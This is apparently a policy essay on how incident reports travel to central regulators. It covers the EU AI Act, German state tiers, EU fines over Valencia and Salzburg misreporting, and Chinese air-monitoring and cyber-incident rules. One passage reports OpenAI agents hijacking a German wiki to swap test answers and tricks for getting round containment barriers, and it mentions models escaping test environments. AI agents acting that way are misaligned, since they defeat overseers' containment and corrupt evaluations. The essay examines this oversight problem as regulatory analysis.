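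This spares companies from reporting the same event twice, and a medical regulator is better at judging whether a device harmed a patient. But it keeps many deaths and injuries out of the AI Act's reporting system, which in healthcare would collect mainly discrimination cases. The Commission's health department might have the reports of deaths while the Commission's AI Office had only the rest. An analyst looking for one flawed model in hospitals, banks and dispatch centres would need access to all these sets of reports, and the sector reports would have to identify the model.

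The Omnibus also moved industrial robots and other machines with AI safety components to the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 73 to those rules by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will then have to report incidents, but their reports may not take the same route as reports of other AI incidents.

### What happens if a country sends nothing

Article 73 uses an existing system to carry notices to the Commission. It refers to Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which uses a rapid alert system called Safety Gate. Authorities use it to warn one another about dangerous products, such as toys that could choke a child or chargers that catch fire. Notices go to the Commission and the other countries, so a warning from Portugal could alert a Polish official to the same software.

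The system fits AI incidents imperfectly. Article 20 mainly covers measures an authority has taken or plans to take whose reasons or effects reach beyond its own country, so an official might argue that a purely local incident needs no notice. The AI Act's wording, "any serious incident, whether or not they have taken action on it", makes that argument weak, but a busy authority may still follow its usual practice. Article 20 also requires details such as a product's origin and supply chain, but it doesn't specifically require authorities to name the general-purpose model a system runs on, which the Commission would most need to know to spot a pattern.

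The Commission can do some checking, because it can read ICSMS, a shared database where national authorities also record investigations. A Portuguese investigation that appears there without a Safety Gate notice would give the Commission a reason to ask questions. But a report that nobody investigates may never appear in the database, and Article 73 gives the Commission no right to inspect a national authority's files.

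The AI Act has no fine for a country that fails to notify, unlike the EU's rules on false deficit and debt statistics. The Commission would have to use the general infringement procedure in the EU treaties. It would first send a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and could then take the country to the Court of Justice. For a breach of this kind, the Court can order a payment only if the country loses and then fails to comply with the judgment. In the condition $B + qF > C$, the penalty $F$ could be large, but the chance $q$ that a country pays it for one missing report is tiny.

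The procedure would work better against a country that persistently withheld reports, because the Commission could point to a pattern. It works best when the breach is public, such as when a country hasn't chosen an authority.

### The position in December 2026

EU member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. In November 2026, 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) relayed a Politico report that 16 of the 27 had missed the deadline. Six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had still not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only preliminary decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against them.

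Denmark hadn't named its national supervisor by 6 August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Denmark isn't among the six, so it has presumably made at least a preliminary decision since then.

Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) reports that Italy completed its enforcement law on 8 October, with the National Cybersecurity Agency as the central enforcer. The agency already receives reports of cyber incidents under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, and can now inspect companies' use of AI without notice. An official there could see that a cyber incident and an AI incident were the same event, which would be harder if two agencies held the reports.

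The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance on incident reporting under Article 73. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A final version does not seem to have appeared, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The draft is meant to align AI Act reporting with the OECD's framework wherever possible, which would make European reports easier to combine with others (European Commission, 2025). It does not cover reports under Article 55.

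It is legally unclear whether Article 73 operates yet. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its start date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Until they apply, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system and so nothing to report. A court could disagree, but a national authority would take a legal risk by fining a company for not reporting, and many countries don't yet have an authority that could impose the fine.

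Even after December 2027, the Act will not cover many high-risk systems. It applies to a system already on sale before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, this exemption extends to new copies of the same type and model. A company that sold its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version for years without having to report incidents. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. If the emergency software in the Portuguese example had been on sale since 2026, the patient's death in 2028 might not have been reportable.

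Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have published a count of serious incident reports. A count of zero under Article 73 would be weak evidence of how often AI systems cause harm. The public knows of individual Article 55 reports mostly because journalists asked about incidents they had already heard of.

### OpenAI's reports and the Commission's questions

The German website was DSEwiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. Thousands of OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tricks for getting round the barriers meant to contain them, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Researchers published their account on 4 September. Three days later, a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but did not say when, according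 to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

The date of the incident report matters because the hijacking happened in the spring. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the hijacking for weeks before saying anything publicly. An incident report sent in May would suggest that the channel worked as an early warning, and one sent in early September that the Commission learned little before the public did.

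Hennis also doubts that the law required a report. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and filling a dormant wiki with messages, as the agents did, is hard to call serious harm to property. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also says that the episode doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, and describes a gap in the European rules for AI systems that misbehave without causing a security incident or measurable harm. California's law has a similar gap, but in Brussels OpenAI filed a report anyway.

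The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, may help explain why. Under the code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. The possible fine is also much larger than California's $1 million. The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

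The AI Office also learned of the Hugging Face hack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before their release. An escape during testing might therefore not be reportable if it involved only an unreleased model, even though a developer's newest and least understood models are usually unreleased.

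The Commission can demand information from model developers without waiting for them to report it. On 29 August, less than a month after the Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

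A developer that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission could use these powers to uncover events that developers don't have to report. According to Hennis, signatories to the code must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, so they should have some record of them, which the Commission could request even though they don't have to submit it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

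These requests resemble an audit right, but they are directed at companies and don't let the Commission search the files of a national authority that hasn't shared a report. The Commission may therefore learn more easily about a failure at OpenAI in California than about one at a hospital supplier in Austria.

### Germany's additional tier

In Germany, an incident report may have to pass through a state authority before it reaches the federal level. The constitution has the 16 states carry out most federal law, and state authorities already check lifts, toys and many other products. A bill that the federal cabinet approved in February 2026 would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, the main authority for the AI Act. But the bodies that already supervise particular products would also handle the AI in them.

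The company would therefore report to the federal agency if a German dispatch centre used the emergency software, but to a Bavarian authority if an AI safety system failed in a lift in Munich. For product safety in general, a federal institute for workplace safety passes the states' notices on to the Commission. An AI notice that followed the same path would go through two German offices before reaching the Commission, and either office could delay it or send it back with questions.

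With 16 states, the twelve incidents in the earlier example could be spread so thinly that no state had more than one.

The Commission can bring an infringement case only against Germany as a whole, even if one state withheld the report. But the German constitution allows the cost of a breach of EU law to be charged to whichever level of government caused it, so a state can't assume that the federal government would pay. This matters little while a penalty is unlikely.

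In Germany, medical device manufacturers report serious incidents to a federal institute, which assesses the risk for the whole country. State authorities inspect companies and can order them to act. The same division for AI would give federal officials every report while leaving inspections to the states.

### The argument over central supervision

Central supervision requires enough staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's powers over model developers began in August, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Omnibus then gave the office more systems to supervise. A small team that receives reports from all over Europe could become a bottleneck, and a report it has no time to read is little more useful to it than one a national authority never forwarded.

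The Omnibus partly addresses this. It requires the office to have adequate resources and lets it hire outside experts, ask national authorities to inspect on its behalf, and recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. However, those resources are subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so the office is not guaranteed any particular number of staff.

National authorities also lose some power to act on what they see. If the Portuguese authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's control has broken the rules, it must send a reasoned request to the office, which has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. That is a long time when a dispatch centre is still using the software, although the authority can warn the centre informally.

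German data protection authorities, most of which belong to the states, raised a related objection in 2025, when the federal government circulated an earlier draft of its bill. The draft gave oversight of AI in policing, migration and the courts to a chamber inside the Federal Network Agency. The authorities argued that EU law assigns this role to them and that a federal agency should not supervise state bodies. The government favoured a single main agency so that companies would have one point of contact and consistent rules. The objection is much stronger for police systems, where an independent local watchdog protects people from the state, than for faulty lifts.

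The EU defends central supervision on the grounds that the same few companies build models and systems that people use in every member country. The Omnibus says that giving the AI Office these cases will make enforcement more coherent and effective. A small national authority would struggle on its own to investigate an American developer, and 27 authorities might reach different conclusions about the same model. Delays in naming national authorities strengthen this case, because a company that must report to the AI Office knows where to send its report, while in six countries it would not yet know which national body was responsible.

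National authorities and the AI Office could both receive incident reports. The Commission could require the AI Office to send each report it receives to the country where the harm occurred as well as to the provider's home country. It could also let companies file Article 73 reports through one EU portal that sends them to the national authority and the AI Office at the same time. Legislators would have to amend the Act to make either arrangement binding, but they have a year to do so because the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027.

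## Valencia and Salzburg: EU fines for misreported regional accounts

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's rules on public finances include a direct fine for member countries that send false figures. The EU has fined Spain over Valencia's accounts and Austria over Salzburg's, holding each national government liable for false figures that a regional body had produced.

The EU adopted these rules after a scandal in Greece. In October 2009, a newly elected Greek government raised the estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of national output to 12.5%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, had questioned Greek figures for years but had little power to inspect the accounts behind them. In July 2010 the EU strengthened Eurostat's audit powers. Its staff can now inspect the accounts of public bodies at every level, including regions, when Eurostat has found serious problems with a country's data.

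### How the fines work

Regulation 1173/2011, in force since 13 December 2011, added a fine for misreporting. It applies only to countries that use the euro, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2010)524* (2011). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (2017) quotes Article 8, which covers any country that misrepresents its deficit or debt "intentionally or by serious negligence". The Commission, which includes Eurostat, may carry out "all investigations necessary" and recommend a fine of up to 0.2% of the country's annual output. The Council, where national ministers meet, decides whether to impose it.

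The calculation starts with a reference amount of 5% of the deficit or debt that the country left out. The Commission can then raise or lower it depending on the effect of the false data, whether the misreporting was deliberate, how many bodies took part, how long it lasted and how well the country cooperated.

A country can't escape a fine by blaming a region. In its *Investigation related to the manipulation of statistics in Austria* (2017), the European Commission relied on settled case law that a country's internal division of powers does not excuse a breach of EU law. Intent or negligence by someone "somewhere in the government sector" is enough. The Commission also thinks that badly organised data flows between public bodies and statisticians can amount to serious negligence. This gives a national government a reason to check its regions' figures before sending them on.

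### Valencia's unrecorded health spending

On 30 March 2012, Spain sent Eurostat its deficit figures for the previous four years. Eurostat published the figures on 23 April after its usual checks, according to the European Parliament's *Economic governance*. On 17 May, Spain told Eurostat that its regions had spent €4.5 billion more than it had reported. Valencia accounted for about €1.9 billion of that, mostly health spending. Valencia's unreported spending had grown from €29 million for 2008 to €862 million for 2011.

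Valencia's regional audit office had approved accounts that left out health bills and broke the rule that governments must record spending when they incur it, even if they pay later. In its *Recommendation for a Council Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2015), the European Commission traced misreporting back to 1988. A separate regional body, Valencia's Court of Auditors, had pointed out the problem every year in public reports, but the audit office ignored the warnings, and nobody at national or EU level acted on them in time.

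The Local's *EU investigates Valencia over 'false' debt figures* (2014) reports that Spain's national statistics agency was the first to alert Eurostat. Eurostat then visited Spain four times in 2012 and 2013. According to EU Reporter, Eurostat also looked at unrecorded spending in the Madrid region but decided this could count as an exceptional adjustment. In July 2014, the Commission opened a formal investigation of Valencia alone.

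The reference amount was 5% of €1.893 billion, or €94.65 million. The Council cut this by 80% to €18.93 million in July 2015. Its *Council Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2015) gives three reasons for the reduction: the false data had little effect on EU budget surveillance, partly because Spain corrected them quickly; one regional body was mainly responsible; and all the Spanish authorities had cooperated. The Commission didn't seek a higher fine for the decades of earlier misreporting because no penalty had existed before December 2011.

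Spain challenged the fine in Case C-521/15 and lost. It argued that the figures were provisional and that EU rules allowed it to revise them. The Court replied that the regulation covers all misrepresentations, including those in provisional data. Spain also argued that only one region was at fault and that it had reported the problem itself. The Court held that negligence depends on how carefully a country checks its data before sending them. It also held that disclosing the problem later can reduce the fine but does not undo the breach.

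Spain also wanted the Council to calculate the fine from the worst year alone, which would have reduced it to €8.62 million. The Court allowed the Council to add up all four years, because otherwise the fine would have ignored how long the misreporting lasted and been less of a deterrent.

The Council addressed its decision to Spain and left open whether Valencia should repay the money. A 2012 Spanish law allows the central government to recover EU penalties from the administration that caused them.

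### Salzburg's hidden debt

Unlike the office in Valencia that ignored public warnings, officials in Salzburg forged documents. From 2002, the Austrian state gave a few finance officials wide powers to make risky investments and exempted their Budget Unit from internal audit. The unit opened hundreds of bank accounts missing from the state's accounting systems, borrowed to pay for the investments, forged signatures and sent false statements to federal auditors. The Commission found hidden accounts from 2003 and thought the false debt figures had probably begun by 2008.

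State officials learned of irregularities in May 2012 but didn't tell the federal auditors, who were then finishing a review of Salzburg's finances. The auditors published that review on the morning of 6 December 2012 and concluded that the state had carried out almost all of their recommendations. The same day, Salzburg's finance minister and two other officials told a press conference that the head of the Budget Unit had hidden a book loss of €340 million.

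Statistics Austria, the national statistics office, learned of a possible problem from that press conference. Its staff referred in an email on 22 January 2013 to the "misreporting and manipulations" they had been exposed to. Nine days later, Eurostat contacted the office on its own initiative after reading about Austrian states' use of financial derivatives. The Austrian statisticians discussed derivatives in general but did not mention any misreporting.

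On 27 March, Salzburg told Statistics Austria that it owed a total of €3,507 million, far more than the office had estimated. Four days later, Austria sent Eurostat its regular debt figures without the correction. When Eurostat asked about derivatives again in April, the office replied that it expected no major revisions. Eurostat learned of the misreporting only on 10 October, the day after the federal auditors published a new report. In March 2014, Austria raised its debt figure for 2012 by €1,192 million, using the total that Salzburg had supplied a year earlier.

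Statistics Austria argued that it had informed Eurostat in January 2013, but the Commission found that its records contradicted this. A better defence is that the office had a total with no breakdown and could not tell which liabilities counted as public debt. It could still have passed on the total with a warning, and Eurostat could then have published Austria's figures with a reservation.

The reference amount for Austria was €59.6 million. The Commission recommended a fine of half that amount, and the Council of the European Union reduced it to €26.82 million in May 2018. In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018), the Council criticised Statistics Austria for its delay but made allowance for the complexity of the derivatives. It addressed the fine to the Republic of Austria and, as with Spain, did not specify what share Salzburg should bear.

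| | Valencia | Salzburg |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from national figures | €1,893 million of spending, 2008–2011 | €1,192 million of debt at the end of 2012 |
| Earliest misreporting found | 1988 | 2008, and hidden bank accounts from 2003 |
| How Eurostat learned | Spain's statistics agency told it | Federal auditors published a report |
| Reference amount | €94.65 million | €59.6 million |
| Fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
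| Fine as a share of the missing amount | 1% | 2.25% |
| Date of fine | July 2015 | May 2018 |

### Did the threat of a fine make countries check their regions?

In the forwarding condition $B + qF > C$, the regulation raises the penalty $F$ and Eurostat's audit right raises the chance of discovery $q$. But the country pays the fine, while the region decides what to put in its accounts. The region's $F$ stays at zero unless the national government passes on the fine or punishes the region in some other way.

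There is little sign that the new penalty changed Valencia's reporting. The European Commission (2015) concluded that the region stopped leaving out bills only after Spain's central government set up a scheme in 2012 to finance regions' unpaid spending. A region that wanted help with its bills presumably had to declare them, so the scheme raised $B$, the benefit of reporting. The regulation had taken effect only a few months earlier and may have encouraged the central government to act, but the financing seems to have mattered more.

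In Austria, the threat of a fine did not get the facts to Eurostat quickly. The federal auditors and Statistics Austria both dealt with Salzburg's accounts but did not communicate for ten months. Statistics Austria could correct Salzburg's figures in its own calculations, but it could not make the state amend them. A fine on the country can do little if the national office that handles the data lacks authority over the region. However, nobody had yet paid a fine under the regulation in 2013, so Austrian officials may not have taken the risk seriously.

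The fines were also small compared with the cap, which would have allowed roughly €2 billion for Spain and nearly €700 million for Austria. Larger fines would be hard to justify for negligence by one region, especially as taxpayers elsewhere in the country might have to pay. The Italian news agency ANSA reported in 2018 that Austria's was only the second such fine. So few fines could mean that the rule deters misreporting or that Eurostat misses most of it.

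Eurostat did not uncover either case through its right to audit. Its visits to Spain came after the Spanish disclosure, and in Austria it asked the right office about the right subject but accepted incomplete answers. The visits were more useful for establishing how much was missing and who was responsible. Eurostat can also put pressure on a country more quickly by publicly casting doubt on its figures. It published a reservation about Austria's data 11 days after learning of the misreporting, while the fine took more than four and a half years.

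### The cost of a late correction

A country that discovers false figures in its own data has to decide whether to admit it. Spain corrected its figures within seven weeks and paid 20% of the reference amount. Austria kept quiet for ten months and paid 45%. Suppose a government expects the same two rates and cares only about the fine. With $R$ as the reference amount, it does better by owning up when

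$$0.20R < q \times 0.45R$$

This requires $q$ to be above 44%. If the fine for concealment were the full reference amount, the threshold would fall to 20%. If a prompt correction carried no fine, any chance of discovery would be enough. The two rates are only a rough guide, since the Council had several reasons for each reduction.

This calculation also leaves out the risk of staying silent longer. Countries report their debt twice a year, so one that hides a false figure has to keep repeating it, which gives the Commission more false notifications to hold against it. Austria sent incorrect data four times in 2012 and 2013, after the regulation took effect, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)93* (2017).

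The Court had good reason to rule that a correction does not erase the breach. Otherwise, a government could send false figures and avoid a fine by correcting them once inspectors came. But the rules could treat a country that comes forward before anyone asks more leniently than one that cooperates only afterwards. EU competition law does this with cartels, where the first company to confess can escape a fine completely. In the Valencia case, the Commission drew on competition law only for its practice of reducing fines by up to 50% for cooperation.

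Spain was not fined for the €2.6 billion of missing spending from other regions disclosed at the same time, so admitting an error does not always lead to a penalty. But the national statisticians who disclose an error can't know in advance whether the Commission will find negligence, and their own government may have to pay a fine.

### Why incidents are harder to check than debts

Every public debt is also someone else's asset, so statisticians can check a government's accounts against its lenders' records. In 2011, Austria's central bank told Statistics Austria that Salzburg had sold €300 million of bonds the year before. The bonds were missing from Salzburg's accounts but appeared in the central bank's data on lenders. Statistics Austria added them to the national debt, along with federal loans that Salzburg had not fully recorded. Without such outside sources, the later correction would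 have been 0.9% of Austria's output instead of 0.4%.

The statisticians corrected the total but did not investigate the reason for the gap. The Commission thought that doing so would have exposed the hidden debt earlier. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it learned from a newspaper about an incident that a lower tier had failed to forward. It should add the incident to its records and then ask what else the lower tier has not forwarded.

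Many AI incidents, such as an escape within a developer's own network, involve no outside party comparable to a lender. A hidden debt also remains owed and accrues interest, while an incident may be over in an hour. A region that reported no debt would attract attention, unlike a country that reported no AI incidents.

The formula for the fines would not transfer easily either. An unreported incident has no hidden sum from which to take 5%, and one missing report could concern a minor fault or the theft of a frontier model. Legislators would need a fixed amount for each missing report or a scale based on severity. A country would also need some protection from fines when its officials had been careful but a company had concealed an incident from them.

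The forwarding step is easier to check. When a company files an incident report with a national authority, the authority could issue a numbered receipt, and the company could send the number to the Commission. The Commission would then know that the report existed even if the country never forwarded it. This would work like the bond records in Austria, with the company in the lender's place. Sending the number would take much less paperwork than filing the full report twice, but it would not reveal incidents that companies never report.

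## China: local officials, automatic monitors and forwarding deadlines

The EU fined Spain and Austria after their regions produced false figures. China responded to false air-quality figures by connecting monitoring stations directly to the central government, so that local officials no longer handled the readings first. For cybersecurity incidents, which include some failures of AI systems, China still relies on provincial offices but gives them one hour to forward the most serious reports.

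### The day the air monitors became automatic

Local officials in China had an incentive to understate pollution because their superiors judged them partly on meeting pollution targets. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) measured how much this distorted the figures. They studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities and knew the exact date each city's monitoring became automatic. Their main measure was PM10, inhalable airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across.

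The researchers use a method called regression discontinuity. They estimate one trend from a station's readings before the switch and another from its readings afterwards, then measure the gap between the two on the day of the switch. Pollution rises and falls with the seasons and factory output, but changing how a city reports it would not make it jump that day. If officials reported the old figures honestly, the two trends should roughly meet.

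After monitoring was automated, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the post-automation average of 99.5. On average, the old figures therefore showed only about two-thirds of the actual pollution, and the increase over them was more than 50%.

Bad weather is unlikely to explain the higher readings, because the cities switched to automatic monitors on different dates and the weather would have had to worsen in each city just as it switched. The different dates also let the researchers follow each city for longer before and after its own switch, which makes a nationwide rise in pollution a less likely explanation. The higher readings also lasted, whereas a windless week or a short burst of factory production would have raised them only briefly.

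New equipment is a more serious alternative explanation, since automatic monitors might read higher than what they replaced. If so, the jump should have been similar everywhere, and it wasn't. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimate was positive in more than 70% of cities and statistically significant in 33 of those. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities, which is hard to explain by equipment alone. They also found more in cities with dirtier air, but that is weaker evidence of manipulation, because a monitor that reads a fixed percentage too high would add more micrograms where pollution is higher.

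The average across cities was 28.2 micrograms, or about 30%, a little lower than the main estimate, perhaps because a large city with many stations counts only once. Because cities varied, the ministry could not have fixed their figures by adjusting each one by the same amount, even if it had known that the national average was about a third too low. It would still have been wrong about which cities needed help most.

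The earlier figures had also misled residents. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after monitoring became automatic, so people had probably been buying less protection than they would have with accurate figures.

### Who looks after the monitors

An automatic station still needs people to maintain it, and someone can interfere with the air before it reaches the sensor. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked monitors with cotton yarn to lower the readings.

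The environment ministry tried to reduce this risk by hiring outside companies. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) describes how the ministry assigned six firms to run the stations at the end of 2015. All six were national suppliers of monitoring equipment, and each received two contracts covering clusters of cities in different parts of the country, so none should have depended on the goodwill of a single city.

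However, local governments could also be the firms' customers. The study found 431 contracts between local governments and the six firms from 2015 to 2018. A firm that hopes to sell equipment to a city has a reason to be lenient about that city's monitors. The researchers check the official readings against satellite data, which neither the city nor the firm can alter.

A contract alone doesn't prove that a firm did a city any favours, because these firms were major suppliers and cities had legitimate reasons to buy from them. The ministry could remove much of the doubt by barring a firm from selling to any city whose stations it runs. The same conflict of interest could arise with AI if a state paid a company to monitor developers and the company also sold them services.

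### Wuhan's missing cases

China built a direct channel for disease reports several years before it automated its air monitors. During the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, it had no effective central system for collecting case reports. By 2006 it had a national real-time online system, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s post-Sars reporting system may explain long delays in announcing new cases*. The New York Times reported, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that a hospital could enter a patient's details and instantly notify health authorities in Beijing. Officials described the system as immune from meddling.

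Yang (2026) describes how the government went on to add automated alerts and further surveillance channels, and in July 2019 held a national exercise that simulated the arrival of an infectious disease from abroad. Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan, held similar exercises before it hosted the World Military Games that year. According to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* (2020), Gao Fu, the head of China's Centre for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters in March 2019 that a new virus would not cause another epidemic on the scale of SARS.

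In December 2019, Wuhan's hospitals began treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia. They should have entered these cases in the system. The Times found that the hospitals instead deferred to local health officials, who withheld information because they did not want to pass on bad news. Wuhan Central Hospital told its doctors not to report any case without their supervisors' approval, according to a leaked document that the South China Morning Post also reported.

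Local officials, by contrast, say the Wuhan and Hubei disease control centres informed the national CDC promptly at the end of December. In February 2020, Hubei gave an award to Zhang Jixian, a doctor who had got her hospital to report several cases to the city and the province on 29 December. But as Good Authority, a political science website, points out, the award is a reminder that nobody had reported the earlier cases. Feng Zijian, a deputy head of the national CDC, said the direct system was "not activated that expeditiously". Both accounts may be partly true, since local officials could have contacted Beijing by other means while the cases stayed out of the system.

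Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that several laboratories had test results in December that pointed to a new virus similar to SARS. The results did reach a disease control system designed to alert the country's top health officials, but they did not lead to a response that could have prepared the public. The missing hospital reports mattered so much because laboratory results could not show how many people were ill or whether those people had infected one another.

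On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about the pneumonia. The notices leaked online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. The National Health Commission sent experts to Wuhan the next day. Echowall notes that this commission is legally responsible for sharing information on infectious diseases, and that the national CDC is only one of about a hundred organisations under it. The CDC therefore could not have warned the public on its own authority, even with a complete set of case reports.

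The gaps continued into January, when Wuhan's health commission announced no new cases for much of the first half of the month. The national commission made the disease notifiable only on 20 January. By then workload was probably part of the problem, because doctors seeing hundreds of patients a day had little time to fill in forms.

The air monitors and the disease system both reported directly to the central government. The monitors sent whatever they measured, but the disease system carried only what someone chose to enter. Most AI incident reports would also depend on people choosing to file them. An engineer might notice a model behaving strangely, and a manager would then decide whether it counted as an incident. If the manager told the engineer not to file a report, Beijing would not receive one, even if reports went there directly instead of through a province.

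### Filing an AI service

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has counterparts in every province. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to assess the security of a public AI service and file the service with the regulator if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots. In practice, the company applies to the provincial office, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office for a decision. A company whose product only uses another company's approved model can generally register the product with the province.

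Provinces may not report incidents to Beijing as reliably as they forward applications that need national approval. They have little opportunity to delay an application, because the company wants to launch its product and will keep asking about its progress. Nobody applies the same pressure after an accident, when the company and the province may both prefer that Beijing not hear about it.

The 2023 measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem and report it to the "relevant" authorities. The provider must also report users it finds using the service for illegal activities. OpenAI had no comparable duty when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. But the Chinese rule sets no deadline in hours, and it focuses on what people make or do with a model, so it might not cover a model that escaped its test environment without producing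 illegal content.

### Five hours to Beijing

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set more detailed deadlines. They apply to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Woo and Chen (2026), in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, point out that the term is likely to include companies in almost any industry. It clearly includes AI developers that offer their models online.

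The operator grades the incident using thresholds in an annex. An ordinary company must report a "relatively serious" or worse incident to the provincial office within four hours. The provincial office must then tell the national office within one hour if the incident is "major" or "especially major", the CAC explained in answers to reporters carried by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. An English translation by China Law Library omits this condition, which makes the forwarding duty look wider than it is.

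| | Relatively serious | Major | Especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaked | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| People who lost essential services | Over 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 10 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 5 million yuan ($0.7 million) | Over 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) |
| Must an ordinary company tell the province? | Yes, within 4 hours | Yes, within 4 hours | Yes, within 4 hours |
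| Must the province tell the national office? | No | Yes, within 1 hour | Yes, within 1 hour |

The table lists only some of the thresholds, and an incident needs to meet only one of them. If an AI company in Hangzhou discovers at 9 a.m. that its chatbot has leaked the personal data of 12 million users, the report must reach the Zhejiang provincial authorities by 1 p.m. and the national office by 2 p.m. In New York, the company would have three days to report the incident if it qualified, and state officials could then choose whether to tell the federal government.

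If the leak affected 9 million users, officials in Zhejiang would still hear about it by 1 p.m. but would have no duty to tell anyone in Beijing. Beijing could therefore miss a pattern. If one flaw caused twelve leaks in four provinces, each affecting 2 million people, together they would affect as many as 24 million. That is well above the threshold for a major incident, but no province would have to forward any of the reports. A weekly list of the smaller incidents would solve this with little extra work, because no one would have to act within the hour.

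*Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (Huld, 2025) describes different reporting routes for other operators. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to inform the police and the department that protects their sector. That department has 30 minutes to report a major incident to the national cyberspace and police authorities. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace unit, which has one hour to pass on a report of a major incident.

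The first report can be brief if the company doesn't yet know the cause, but it must still describe the incident, its effects and what the company has done about it. The official form gives the company 72 hours to add what it has learned, including the likely cause, the route of any attack and the weaknesses involved. The company must then submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. This is much more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires.

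Companies can file reports through a hotline, a website and several other channels, including WeChat. The website and one of the WeChat accounts belong to CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre. If CNCERT staff can read everything filed through these two channels, Beijing may already have reports that a province isn't obliged to forward. The CAC's explanation gives provincial offices formal responsibility but doesn't specify who can read the reports.

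Reporting this quickly means relying on rough estimates, because four hours after an attack few companies know how many people it has affected or how much money they have lost. A company that wants to avoid attention can in good conscience choose a low estimate, and a province that doesn't want to trouble Beijing has no reason to dispute it. In Wuhan, too, reporting depended largely on who decided whether a case belonged in the system.

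### Penalties for companies and officials

The measures set no fines of their own and rely on other laws for penalties. Amendments to one of these, the Cybersecurity Law, made its penalties tougher from 1 January 2026. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, explains that authorities could previously fine a company for neglecting its basic security duties only if it refused to correct the neglect or had endangered cybersecurity. They can now fine it for the neglect alone. After serious harm, such as a very large data leak, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for the company and 1 million yuan for each person responsible.

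If personal data are involved, the maximum fine rises to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The incident measures call for heavier punishment when a late, false or concealed report leads to serious harm. But a company may escape punishment altogether if it had sensible protections, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time. AnJie Broad Law Firm's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) describes this as an incentive to build a sound compliance system. Spain received no such exemption, although it reported Valencia's missing spending itself.

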